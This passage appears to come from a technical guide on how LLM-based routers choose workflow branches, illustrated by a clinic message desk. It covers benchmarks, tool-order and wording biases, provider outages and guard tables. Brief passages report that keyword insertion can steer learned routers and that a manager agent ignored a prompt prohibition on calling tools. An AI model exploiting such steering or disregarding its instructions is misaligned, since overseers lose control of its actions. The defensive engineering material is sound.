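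How strongly the clinic should prefer Router B depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing one urgent patient is as bad as making m unneeded calls, Router A's errors are as bad as 20m unneeded calls, and Router B's are as bad as 2m + 60. Router B is better when m is larger than 3⅓. Hardly anyone would set m lower than that for a clinic, but a shop that routes complaints might.

Averaging recall over the four branches gives 75% for Router A and about 93% for Router B, which reverses their ranking by accuracy. An average may not show which branch is failing, so developers should report recall for each branch where misses matter. Twenty urgent messages are too few to estimate recall precisely.

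### Paraphrases and longer lists of tools

These scores don't measure whether a router would handle a request the same way if the patient had worded it differently. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested the effect of rewording on 200 requests that each required a model to call the right tool with the right arguments. They had a language model rephrase each request without changing its meaning. The scores of nine models fell by 8% to 19%.

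Models picked the wrong tool after a paraphrase much less often than the headline drop suggests. Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatched argument values, and most of those came from the scoring. For example, the answer key accepted "Miami" and "Miami, Florida" as a location but not "Miami, FL".

The same study kept the original wording and added about three related tools to each list, raising the average from 2.7 tools to 5.6. Scores fell by 1% to 8%, and choosing the wrong tool accounted for 23% to 56% of the resulting failures, depending on the model. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better with six tools.

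Much longer lists can also lead models to call tools too rarely. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) lets models that operate a computer call tools instead of clicking through menus. When the prompt described all 158 tools, models became much less likely to use any of them, which the researchers attribute to the length of the descriptions. A router with this problem takes its default path too often, and a test that counts only wrong tool calls would miss it.

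### The order of the options

Developers usually give no thought to the order in which they list tools, but it can affect which one a model uses. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 two tools with the same function, description and arguments. The model correctly used the first-listed tool in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%.

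Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found the same preference in newer models. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools from different suppliers, so one list may contain several tools for the same job. In August and September 2026, the researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on five tasks with 50 requests each. They varied one feature of the tools at a time and rotated the tools' positions in the list. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, all five models picked whichever was listed first in 92% to 100% of trials.

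To separate the effect of order from the effect of wording, Li and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, which gives the probability of choosing the tool in position i as

Pr(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the wording under test and 0 if it has the alternative, β is the effect of that wording, and γᵢ is the effect of position i. With position held equal, a tool with the tested wording is exp(β) times as likely to be chosen as one with the alternative. Among the estimates that clearly differed from zero, the median size of β was 1.48 for changes to a server's name (one version about 4 times as likely to be chosen as the other) and 3.82 for changes to a tool's parameters (about 46 times as likely).

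*Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that the direction of the order effect differed between models. With identical listings, the first position raised a tool's share by 72 points in two small OpenAI models. Order mattered most when the listings gave the model no other basis for choosing.

In most of these experiments every option was acceptable, so a preference for the first one did not harm the user. When two branch descriptions in a clinic's router both seem to fit a patient's message, such as "questions about medicines" and "prescription renewals", their order in the list may determine where the message goes. *BiasBusters* (2025) recommends shuffling the list for each request, which evens out the effect of position but not a model's preference for particular tools. Shuffling suits a marketplace of equivalent tools, but in a clinic it would send identical messages to different branches.

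### The wording of tool descriptions

Small changes to a tool's description can matter as much as its position. Li and colleagues offered models two email tools that were identical except for the name of one parameter. When the parameter was named `to` in one tool and `recipient_id` in the other, models chose the `recipient_id` tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. With `receiver` in place of `recipient_id`, that share was 35% to 51%. The researchers think models avoided `recipient_id` because it suggests an internal number, while the request supplied an email address. Giving both parameters the same written explanation removed the difference.

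One of their tests produced real errors. The request was to copy a second person on a message, and only one of the two tools had a `cc` field. All five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. But when that tool also used the parameter name `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the rest, the unhelpful name led them to choose the tool without a `cc` field, which couldn't do the job.

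Wording also affects whether a model calls a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 called the available tool on 45%, 92% and 77% of problems about graphs, depending on which of three descriptions it received. The calling rate of the larger Qwen2.5 72B varied even more, by 99 percentage points, across different wordings of the question. These wordings contained different instructions about the format of the answer. Once they all ended in the same sentence, the variation vanished for Qwen2.5 72B, but not for the smaller models.

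An attacker can also write text that steers a learned router, so sensitivity to wording is a security problem as well as a source of accidental errors.

### Routers trained to choose between models

The most closely studied routers are those that choose a language model for each prompt, and their classifiers work much like those that choose a workflow branch. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested three open routers trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers and two commercial routers from Amazon.

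The open routers mostly chose a model by the prompt's topic rather than its difficulty. They sent 98% to 100% of very simple, single-operation arithmetic problems to the expensive model, while the two commercial routers sent 70% and 64%. When the researchers added mathematical or programming keywords to prompts on other topics that the router had been sending to the cheap model, 98% of the decisions switched to the expensive one. The router had evidently learned something close to a keyword rule, though people could not read it as they could a written rule.

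Its results were just as sensitive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of mathematics prompts sent to the expensive model from 100% to 0%. The sample is small, with 160 questions across eight categories, or about 20 on mathematics, but the result shows that a seemingly small change in the threshold can reroute a whole category.

It is hard to say whether such results carry over to agent selection, because most studies there measure something else. In *GraphPlanner*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a router that picks both a model and a role (planner, executor or summarizer) at each step. They report an average accuracy gain of up to 9.3% over earlier routers across 14 tasks. The training reward is the score of the final answer minus a penalty for computation, and the evaluation measures the same two things, so a poor choice of role counts as a success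 if the answer is still correct. For the clinic, this would be like judging the router by whether patients eventually recovered.

### Would a stronger model solve the problem?

Many developers expect these errors to fade as models improve, and some evidence supports them. In 2019, BERT trained on the standard CLINC150 training set recognised at most about half of the out-of-scope requests. Haiku 4.5 recognises 85.6% without any examples. Li and colleagues found that when parameter names were clear, an explicit requirement, such as the copied email, overrode the order of the tools in all five of their models. Language models also handle negation and unusual phrasing far better than a keyword list does, so a current model would very likely get both chest messages at the start of this section right.

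Other results do not fit that expectation. Haiku scored 89.2% on in-scope requests, below the 96.9% BERT scored seven years earlier, because BERT had learned from 100 examples of each intent. Adding examples to the prompt might close much of that gap, but someone would have to collect and label them. The preference for the first option also did not appear to weaken between GPT-4.1 and the 2026 models, although the two studies used different tasks.

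More capable models can also be more likely to act when they should not. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested whether models avoid using a skill, a packaged set of instructions for a particular kind of job, when it does not apply. The six models disagreed on only nine of the 53 tasks where the skill did not apply. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two of the larger models on the market this year, accounted for most of the inappropriate uses. The study links this to how closely both models match systems that try a skill first, so training habits may explain the errors better than a lack of ability. Either way, a clinic that replaced its router with one of these models could see fewer abstentions on messages that no branch covers.

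A large model that reasons before it answers might beat all of these scores. Li and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and Rodrigues and Vas tested only one small language model. However, recent models' scores on CLINC150 may be inflated, because the dataset has been public since 2019 and they may have seen its questions in training.

Some of the instability has little to do with ability. When two descriptions fit a message equally well, a more capable model has no more information about which one the clinic wants. The clinic can prevent such ties by writing descriptions that don't overlap, but a new model may break the remaining ones differently from the old model. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash tended to choose opposite versions of the same server name. A team that replaces its model therefore needs to measure recall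 for each branch again, even if the new model scores higher on every public benchmark.

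## What goes wrong when a route depends on an outside service?

A clinic that rents a model from another company may not know when to retest its router, because the company can change how it handles requests while the clinic's program stays the same. This is less of a problem for a team that runs its own model, since the team knows when it has replaced the model.

Take the message from the patient who asks for a renewal but has used the inhaler every hour since last night. Suppose the clinic's language-model router now looks up the patient's recent prescriptions and adds them to the prompt. It also reads the descriptions of the branches from a tool server that a software supplier runs. It then sends everything to a hosted model and waits up to ten seconds for a label. On Monday the model returns "nurse". On Tuesday the same message could go to renewals for any of these reasons:

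| Outside the program | What changed by Tuesday | Why the message goes to renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model version | The provider put a new model behind the same name | The new model treats "renew" as the main request |
| Provider's own routing | The provider sent the request to a smaller model or a badly configured server | The weaker answer overlooks the hourly use |
| Sampling and batching | The random draw or the rounding came out differently | "Renewal" narrowly beats "nurse" |
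| Tool descriptions | The supplier added "including inhalers" to the renewal description | The renewal branch seems to fit better |
| Retrieved records | The lookup failed and returned an empty list | The model doesn't see last month's emergency steroids |
| Time-outs and rate limits | No label arrived within ten seconds | A backup rule chooses renewals |

If the clinic saves every complete prompt, an engineer can compare the prompts from the two days and find the new description or the missing record. If the model, the server or the random draw changed instead, the prompts are identical and comparing them won't reveal the cause. Ordinary code can prevent the problems with the description and the record by comparing the supplier's descriptions with an approved copy and checking that the lookup succeeded.

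### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

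The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The clinic's label can depend on how many other people are using the provider's servers. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same moment into a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Another common explanation for the varying results is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found that this isn't the main cause, because the same set of requests processed together gives the same result every time.

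A router that replies with one word is probably affected much less than you would expect from 80 different replies, because rounding can change the label only when two labels are almost tied. A router that writes out its reasoning first can diverge at any of hundreds of tokens, and an early difference may lead to a different label.

Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the company had put little effort into making it faster. A team that runs its own model can make this change itself, but a customer of a hosted service depends on the provider to make it. Changing the hardware or software can still alter the results. A perfectly repeatable router may also still be wrong, for example by sending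 every patient with worsening asthma to renewals.

Bugs can also make a model choose the wrong token at temperature zero. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the company found one of its systems occasionally dropping the most probable token at that setting. Parts of the calculation ran at different precision and gave different results for which token was most probable.

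### Two provider incidents in 2025

Most of that postmortem concerns faults from August and September 2025, including a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased that share, and it peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

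About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September.

Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Two other bugs were causing different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change. A simple regular test might not have helped much in the early weeks. Of 200 test requests sent one night in mid-August, one or two would have reached the wrong servers, and the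 answers might still have been acceptable.

OpenAI's incident was shorter. GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 with an automatic switcher that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and whether the user explicitly asked the model to think hard. OpenAI kept training the switcher on signals such as when users changed models themselves. Smaller models took over when a user reached a usage limit.

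The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the switcher had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Willison (2025) reproduced the full statement, and Axios also reported it in *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Altman didn't say how many conversations were affected. He also said that OpenAI was adjusting the switcher's decision boundary, so the repaired switcher would send some prompts to a different model than originally intended. The switcher was part of ChatGPT, so a program that called a named model through OpenAI's programming interface (API) would not have gone through it.

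Both incidents concern model serving, meaning which machine or model answers a request. Neither company measured how often a customer's workflow took the wrong branch, and the 16% doesn't estimate that, because a degraded model may still return the right one-word label. But errors can accumulate in agent workflows the same way they did in these incidents. A low error rate per request can affect a large share of users, and a router that reuses its last choice repeats its mistakes, much as a wrong handoff persists when the specialist keeps the conversation.

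### Comparable cases in 2026

An incident in spring 2026 was closer to workflow routing because it affected Anthropic's agent framework, the Claude Agent SDK, as well as Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company released a change on 26 March that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug also cleared it on every later turn. The agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users reported repetition and odd tool choices. The bug passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and engineers took over a week to confirm the cause. The API was unaffected, so testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

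On 16 April, Anthropic also added an instruction limiting the length of the model's text between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction after four days. InfoQ (2026) adds that internal staff had been using different builds from the public. It also reports that an independent audit of 234,760 tool calls by Stella Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm everything in her audit.

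Some failures spread from one company to another. OpenAI (2026) traced about 30 minutes of API errors, which began at about 4:26 p.m. Pacific time on 4 March (00:26 UTC on 5 March), to an internal scheduling system that ran a large batch of queued actions at once. GitHub's *Some OpenAI models degraded in Copilot* (2026) reports that an outage in the company's coding assistant began at that same minute and attributes it to the upstream provider. This was almost certainly the same fault, and it affected about 30% of Copilot requests for one model. A clinic that buys its message desk from a supplier could likewise lose its router because of a fault at a company it has no contract with.

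Malformed replies can be harder to notice than an outage with clear errors. According to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), an OpenAI model intermittently returned incomplete or malformed replies for about 11 hours in August 2026. At the clinic, messages with malformed labels would go to the clerk, and the only sign of the fault might be a longer queue.

### When the provider switches models on purpose

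OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers reroute suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that they sometimes flag legitimate work. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user who had noticed slower and different answers posted a log in which GPT-5.2 had replied. The report is unverified and the cause of the switch is uncertain, but the case shows why a program should save both the model name it requested and the one returned with each reply.

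A provider may also decline to answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several Claude models have classifiers that can decline a request, and the refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for success. A refusal that comes before any output has empty content. If the clinic's program stores that as an empty label, the routing function sends the message to the clerk, even if the patient has described an overdose. The wording of a prompt or tool description can also trigger a refusal, for example by including a field for the model's full reasoning, which a developer might well add to make routing easier to audit. Anthropic suggests requesting a short explanation instead.

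Anthropic can retry a refused request on a second model. But if the second model is overloaded, the service skips the retry and returns the refusal, so a fallback that worked in testing may fail when traffic is heavy. After a successful fallback, later requests in that conversation go straight to the second model for about an hour, but the program must handle a return to the first model at any time.

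Developers can add model switching themselves. Shivam's *AI agents are changing how companies choose which AI model* describes NVIDIA's NeMo Switchyard, which can change the model partway through an agent's task in response to tool results or errors. A failed database call could then determine which model chooses the next step.

### Time-outs, retries and fallbacks as branches

Suppose the clinic keeps its old keyword patterns as a backup for times when the model is slow:

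```
def classify(state):
    try:
        label = ask_model(state, timeout=10)
    except (TimeoutError, RateLimitError):
        label = keyword_route(state)   # the old patterns
    return {"label": label}
```

If the model call for the inhaler message times out, the old patterns send the message to renewals, and the graph runs that branch without an error. The saved state looks the same as if the model had chosen renewals. The developers may never have tested this path, because calls from their own machines nearly always finish in time.

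The damage is also hard to see in an average. If a share p of calls uses the backup, recall for urgent messages is

recall = (1 − p) × r_model + p × r_backup

Suppose the model has a recall of 90% and the patterns used when it fails have a recall of 40%. If 1% of calls time out, overall recall falls only to 89.5%. If a third of calls fail during an outage, it falls to about 73%.

A safer backup would use the patterns to send messages to the nurse and send everything else to the clerk, with a note that the model did not respond. For sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed when review is unavailable", which means blocking the action. At the clinic, blocking an automatic renewal is reasonable, but blocking a call from the nurse could be dangerous, so each branch needs its own rule. A long outage could also overload the clerk, whose queue normally gets 220 of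 the day's 1,000 messages and would get nearly all of them.

A time-out means only that no reply arrived. The service may already have acted, so a retry can repeat the action. Paging the nurse twice does little harm, but repeating a renewal request could issue two prescriptions unless both requests carry the same identifier and the pharmacy system discards duplicates. Retries also add load when a service is already struggling. When a faulty deployment made ChatGPT reject requests on 12 February 2026, the rate of successful conversation requests dropped by about 35% at the worst point, and retries temporarily increased traffic (OpenAI, 2026).

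Error codes can mislead as well. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, an independent newsletter article, describes a fault in June 2026 that mistakenly gave OpenAI's Codex users "too many requests" errors for about fifty minutes. A program that responded only by waiting would have been stuck while the fault lasted. The article also warns against falling back to another model on the same failing service. Switching to another company may not help either, since ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September.

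### What version pinning can fix

Pinning means requesting a specific model version, such as `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`, instead of a general name that the provider can point at a newer model. Pinning gives the team time to test a replacement, which may handle the framework's messages differently and may need new approval.

Pinning the model version would not have prevented most of the incidents above. The misdirected Sonnet 4 requests already specified the right model. The bug that cleared old reasoning was in Anthropic's agent software, so developers would have needed to pin that software too. Settings also need explicit values, because defaults can change. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and most users stayed on the new default until the company reversed it a month later.

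Pinned models can also disappear. In *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, Codex users reported that two models they had used on 9 March 2026 were unavailable the next day. According to a notice quoted there, OpenAI had restricted the models to paying subscribers to preserve capacity, but some users on paid plans reported the same error. If a program has an automatic fallback, losing access to a model this way could make the backup branch its normal route.

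If the clinic ran an open model on its own machines, it would control updates and batching, but it would also be responsible for outages.

### Recorded replies and regression runs

A developer can record a model's replies and use them in tests instead of calling the model again. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, and they show whether a change to the clinic's own code has altered a route. They can't detect a change in the hosted model because they don't call it. The recordings also become outdated when someone edits the prompt, since the replies were to the old version. Recordings from ordinary days may contain no refusals, time-outs or malformed labels, so developers have to add those by hand.

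A regression run sends a fixed set of labelled messages through the live system and compares the results with earlier ones. The clinic should do this after every announced update and on a schedule, since a provider may make unannounced changes. Small changes are hard to detect. With 200 urgent test messages and 90% recall, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a drop of three points could easily be chance. Comparing the results message by message is more sensitive, but the clinic still needs repeated runs to separate a real change from random variation.

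Test runs also have to reproduce the conditions under which the system fails. Tests that always start a new conversation would have missed Anthropic's reasoning bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. A test run at night, when the provider's servers are lightly loaded, may never reach the time-out branch that patients' messages take on a busy Monday morning.

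## How should branch selection be specified?

A regression run can show that the clinic's router now routes a message differently than it did last month, but it can't show which branch is right unless somebody has written that down. Engineers who build control software for aircraft and reactors have had the same problem for decades, and many of them write the rule for choosing a branch as a table.

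### Tables for aircraft and reactors

The Software Cost Reduction method, or SCR, goes back to a requirements document from the late 1970s for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, explain the notation with a simplified reactor safety system. It adds coolant to the core when water pressure is too low, unless an operator has overridden it:

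| Water pressure | Injection off | Injection on |
|---|---|---|
| High or permitted | always | never |
| Too low | overridden | not overridden |

Each cell holds the condition for the action at the top of its column. If the conditions in a row are c₁ to cₙ, a sound table has two properties:

Completeness: c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ = true

Consistency: cⱼ ∧ cₖ = false for every pair of different cells

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A router is complete if every combination of input and state has a branch, and consistent if no combination has more than one. If both cells of the bottom row contained "overridden", the table would be inconsistent with the override on, because injection would be both on and off. It would be incomplete with the override off, because it wouldn't specify whether injection is on or off.

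These checks need no knowledge of reactors, so a program can do them. Heitmeyer and colleagues ran one on a revised A-7 specification that two teams had already reviewed carefully. It reported 19 errors in 36 condition tables. Of these, 17 were real, and all 17 were gaps. Nine occurred where a variable had three possible values and the table covered only two. Another three appeared because a revision had added a fourth steering phase and nobody had updated some of the tables. Human reviewers may miss gaps more often than overlaps because both overlapping conditions are on the page, while noticing a gap requires knowing every value a variable can take.

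The program also checked three larger tables, with 700 rows in total, that define how the aircraft's software moves between modes. It found 57 overlaps, though a few probably involve events that can't happen. All the checks together took about four minutes on a 1990s workstation.

Heimdahl and Leveson used similar tables in a language called RSML. According to Heitmeyer and colleagues, an RSML tool checked large parts of the specification of TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of possible collisions, and found errors that an extensive manual review had missed.

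Such tools also raise false alarms. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements* describes checks on a large commercial avionics system written in RSML. The first version of the tool treated each condition as either true or false and ignored its meaning. A tool like that would report an overlap between "last renewal under 20 days ago" and "last renewal over 60 days ago", even though both can't be true at once. The researchers concluded that avoiding large numbers of false reports often requires theorem proving. A router whose conditions are short lists of values mostly avoids this problem, because a program can try every combination.

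### The model proposes and code decides

A table can list every label the router might return, provided the labels form a closed list, but it can't list every message a patient might write. The clinic's language model can therefore return the label "renewal", and ordinary code can use the table to determine whether a renewal follows.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) describe this arrangement in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. The model proposes an action from a finite vocabulary, a checker that contains no language model allows or denies it, and a trusted adapter carries out whatever the checker allowed. They prove that if every action passes through a correct checker, nothing the model writes can cause a denied action. This is close to true by definition, but it is useful in practice because a malicious message, however persuasive, can change only the proposal.

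*Before the Tool Call* (2026) adds a third outcome, escalation, and requires the checker to deny the action when the agent's credentials are invalid or the policy is unavailable. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) records the proposed action and the executed action separately. If the clinic does the same, it can distinguish a router that never proposes a bad renewal from one that proposes ten a day that the table blocks.

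A prohibition in the prompt is much weaker than a restriction in the code. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, built a calculator from three CrewAI agents and instructed the manager agent to delegate and never call the arithmetic tools itself. They ran the same sum 290 times, and in most runs the manager called the tools anyway. They suggest adding one entry to the code that gives the manager an explicit empty tool list. The model was Llama 3.3 70B, and a newer one might follow the instruction more often, but the empty list doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

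Some agent products already let developers specify branch selection in code. In Salesforce's Agent Script, a transition command takes effect before the model receives its prompt, so a developer can make the transition depend on a coded condition.

### A guard table for the clinic

The clinic wants to renew a prescription automatically only if the label is "renewal", the patient's identity is verified, and the drug is not controlled. (A controlled drug is one whose supply the law restricts, such as a strong opioid.) A first draft for messages labelled "renewal" might have three rules:

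- A: identity verified and drug not controlled → renew automatically
- B: drug controlled → clerk
- C: identity not verified → ask the patient to confirm their identity

If "controlled" is either true or false, these rules are complete. With V for "verified" and K for "controlled", (V ∧ ¬K) ∨ K ∨ ¬V is always true. But the program looks up the drug in the clinic's records, and a lookup can fail, so the drug's status has a third value:

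| | Not controlled | Controlled | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verified | renew (A) | clerk (B) | no rule |
| Identity not verified | ask (C) | clerk (B) and ask (C) | ask (C) |

The gap is the same mistake as the A-7's missing third values. The result depends on how the developer wrote the code, and an `if` statement that tests only whether the drug is "controlled" would allow the renewal when the lookup fails.

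The overlap needs a decision from the clinic. A developer who happens to write rule B above rule C has settled the matter without anyone noticing. Suppose the clinic sends all controlled drugs to the clerk, who has to check identity for those anyway, and treats unknown drugs the same way. The repaired table, with the other labels added, has eight rows:

| Row | Label | Identity | Drug | Identity requests so far | Next step |
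|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nurse | any | any | any | nurse |
| 2 | renewal | verified | not controlled | any | renew automatically |
| 3 | renewal | any | controlled or unknown | any | clerk |
| 4 | renewal | not verified | not controlled | 0 or 1 | ask for identity |
| 5 | renewal | not verified | not controlled | 2 | clerk |
| 6 | appointment | any | any | any | appointment |
| 7 | clerk | any | any | any | clerk |
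| 8 | none | any | any | any | clerk, marked "no label" |

Code writes "none" when the model's reply is missing, malformed or a refusal. The five labels, two identity states, three drug states and three possible request counts make 90 combinations. A short script can try them all and confirm that each matches exactly one row. It should run again after every change to catch errors such as a new vaccination label with no row, which would repeat the A-7's steering-phase mistake.

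The check covers only single decisions. Ruling out another path that reaches the renewal step without going through the table requires a proof over the whole workflow graph.

The table also depends on the values in its columns being correct. Identity should come from the login system and the drug's status from an official list. If a model guesses wrong about which prescription the patient means, a request for a controlled drug can be routed as if the drug were uncontrolled. The clinic could avoid this by having patients pick the prescription from a list.

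### Loop limits and the default branch

Row 4 creates a loop because the patient's reply brings the case back to the table. Every pass through row 4 adds one to the count and no row reduces it, so the third pass goes to row 5. Ordinary code has to keep this count and save it with the case so that a restart doesn't reset it to zero. A framework's overall cap on rounds is far too high to limit this loop.

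A count doesn't limit how long a case can wait. If the patient never replies, the case stays at the identity request indefinitely, and the completeness check won't find the problem because the table has no column for time. The clinic needs another rule, perhaps that an unanswered request goes to the clerk after two hours. The reply also needs a new label, in case the patient answers "It's me, but I'm struggling to breathe now."

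A specification can pass formal checks of this kind and still omit something important. Leveson's *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* describes 26 criteria from the mid-1980s for finding missing, incorrect and ambiguous requirements. The list has since grown to more than 60, and engineers use it as a checklist on real systems.

A final row reading "anything else → clerk" would make any table complete, including the faulty draft. Trying the rules in order and stopping at the first match also makes any table consistent. Both are sensible safeguards in running code, but they hide the mistakes that the checks are meant to find. Developers should check the explicit rows first, then add the catch-all and have it raise an alert, since it should never run if the explicit rows are complete.

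Where the default leads also matters. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a policy engine works through a sorted list of rules, acts on the first that applies, and allows the action if none does. That suits an engine looking for known suspicious patterns, but it lets through any pattern its developers forgot. The clinic's default has to be a branch where a person reads the message soon. An unlabelled message may well be urgent, so row 8 carries a mark, and the clerk should open those messages first.

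### What "urgent" means

The inhaler message from earlier sections is still handled incorrectly. The patient has logged in, the drug is not controlled, and the model has proposed "renewal", so row 2 applies and the system renews the inhaler for someone whose asthma is getting worse. The table is complete and consistent, and the rule was applied correctly, but the model's label was wrong.

SCR distinguishes quantities in the world, such as the actual water pressure, from the data that sensors report about them. Engineers can write requirements about either, and they describe the sensors separately. At the clinic, the patient's need for care is the real quantity, the label is the reported value, and the language model is the sensor. The guard table covers only what happens after the model produces the label.

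A further guard that checks the patient's records can sometimes help. If the records show that this patient needed emergency steroids last month, the guard could send the renewal request to the nurse regardless of its label. A guard on early renewals would not catch this patient, who has been overusing the inhaler only since last night. Guards like these rely on structured facts, so they would miss the many urgent messages that come from patients with unremarkable records.

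For the rest, the clinic has to define the label in words. "Urgent: the patient may need care today" leaves most of the work to the reader. A fuller definition might include any breathing problem that is new or worse than usual, any chest symptom in the last 24 hours, and any sign that a medicine has stopped working. Examples near the boundary then do much of what a rule would do, especially in pairs with one difference between them:

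| Message | Allowed branches | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Please renew my inhaler, I'm down to the last few doses." | renewal | No change in symptoms |
| "Please renew my inhaler, I'm using it far more than usual." | nurse | More use suggests worse asthma |
| "My tablets make me dizzy." | nurse or clerk | Nurses disagree, and either way a person reads it soon |

The last row deliberately allows two branches. Heitmeyer and colleagues restrict their own model to tables that give one answer, but they accept that requiring a single answer can specify more than necessary. The guard table must give one next step because the program has to do something, but the definition of a correct label can allow more than one branch where experts do.

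To find out how much room they need, the clinic can have two nurses label the same messages independently. Suppose each marks 20 of 200 messages as urgent, and 13 of those are the same messages. They then agree on 186 of the 200 labels, or 93%. They would agree on 82% by chance alone, so their kappa is only about 0.61. If the first nurse's labels were the answer key, the second nurse's recall would be only 65%. To reach 90% recall on that key, a router would have to match the first nurse's urgent labels more closely than the second nurse did.

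The 14 disputed messages therefore deserve more discussion than the other 186. Some will be disputed because the definition is vague, and clearer wording will settle them. For the rest, the clinic can either accept either branch or, more cautiously, count a message as urgent if at least one nurse does.

### A separate limit for each misroute

Even with good definitions the router will make mistakes, and the specification has to set out how many of each kind the clinic will accept. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis used in aviation, gives a systematic way to list them. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, start from losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them, then examine every command a controller can give. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

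1. The controller doesn't give it when it should.
2. The controller gives it when it shouldn't.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. A continuous command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The main example is an aircraft's automatic brake, which is unsafe if it engages during a normal take-off. Each entry must include the circumstances that make the command dangerous, and these must be facts about the world. For the clinic, the entry would be "renews the inhaler while the patient's asthma is getting worse". It would not include "because it takes the message for a routine one", since that is a cause, and causes belong to a later step. Engineers then turn each entry into a constraint, such as "must not renew while the patient's asthma is getting worse".

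*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the same four questions to the controls around advanced AI and finds several unsafe cases for each control action. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a calendar agent that moves a work meeting and reveals in the email to colleagues that the user has an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease. They sort the resulting rules by whether an action is blocked, must follow another action, is allowed freely, or needs the user's confirmation. They have checked a formal model of this design but have not yet built the component that would enforce it.

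The clinic's code can enforce "must not renew a controlled drug automatically" because drug status is in the table, so the limit for that error is zero. No column records whether asthma is worsening, so code can't enforce that constraint, and the clinic has to set an error limit and measure the router against it.

STPA doesn't supply the number. It is a worst-case method, and the handbook's own constraints contain placeholders such as "within TBD seconds". One way to fill them in is to divide the number of errors the clinic could tolerate in a period by the number of chances to make them:

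limit = errors tolerated / messages that could suffer the error

With 20 urgent messages a day there are about 600 a month. The tolerances below are invented, and in practice the clinic's doctors and nurses would have to set them:

| Misroute | What happens to the patient | Tolerated | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled drug renewed automatically | Drug may be misused | none | 0 (enforced by code) |
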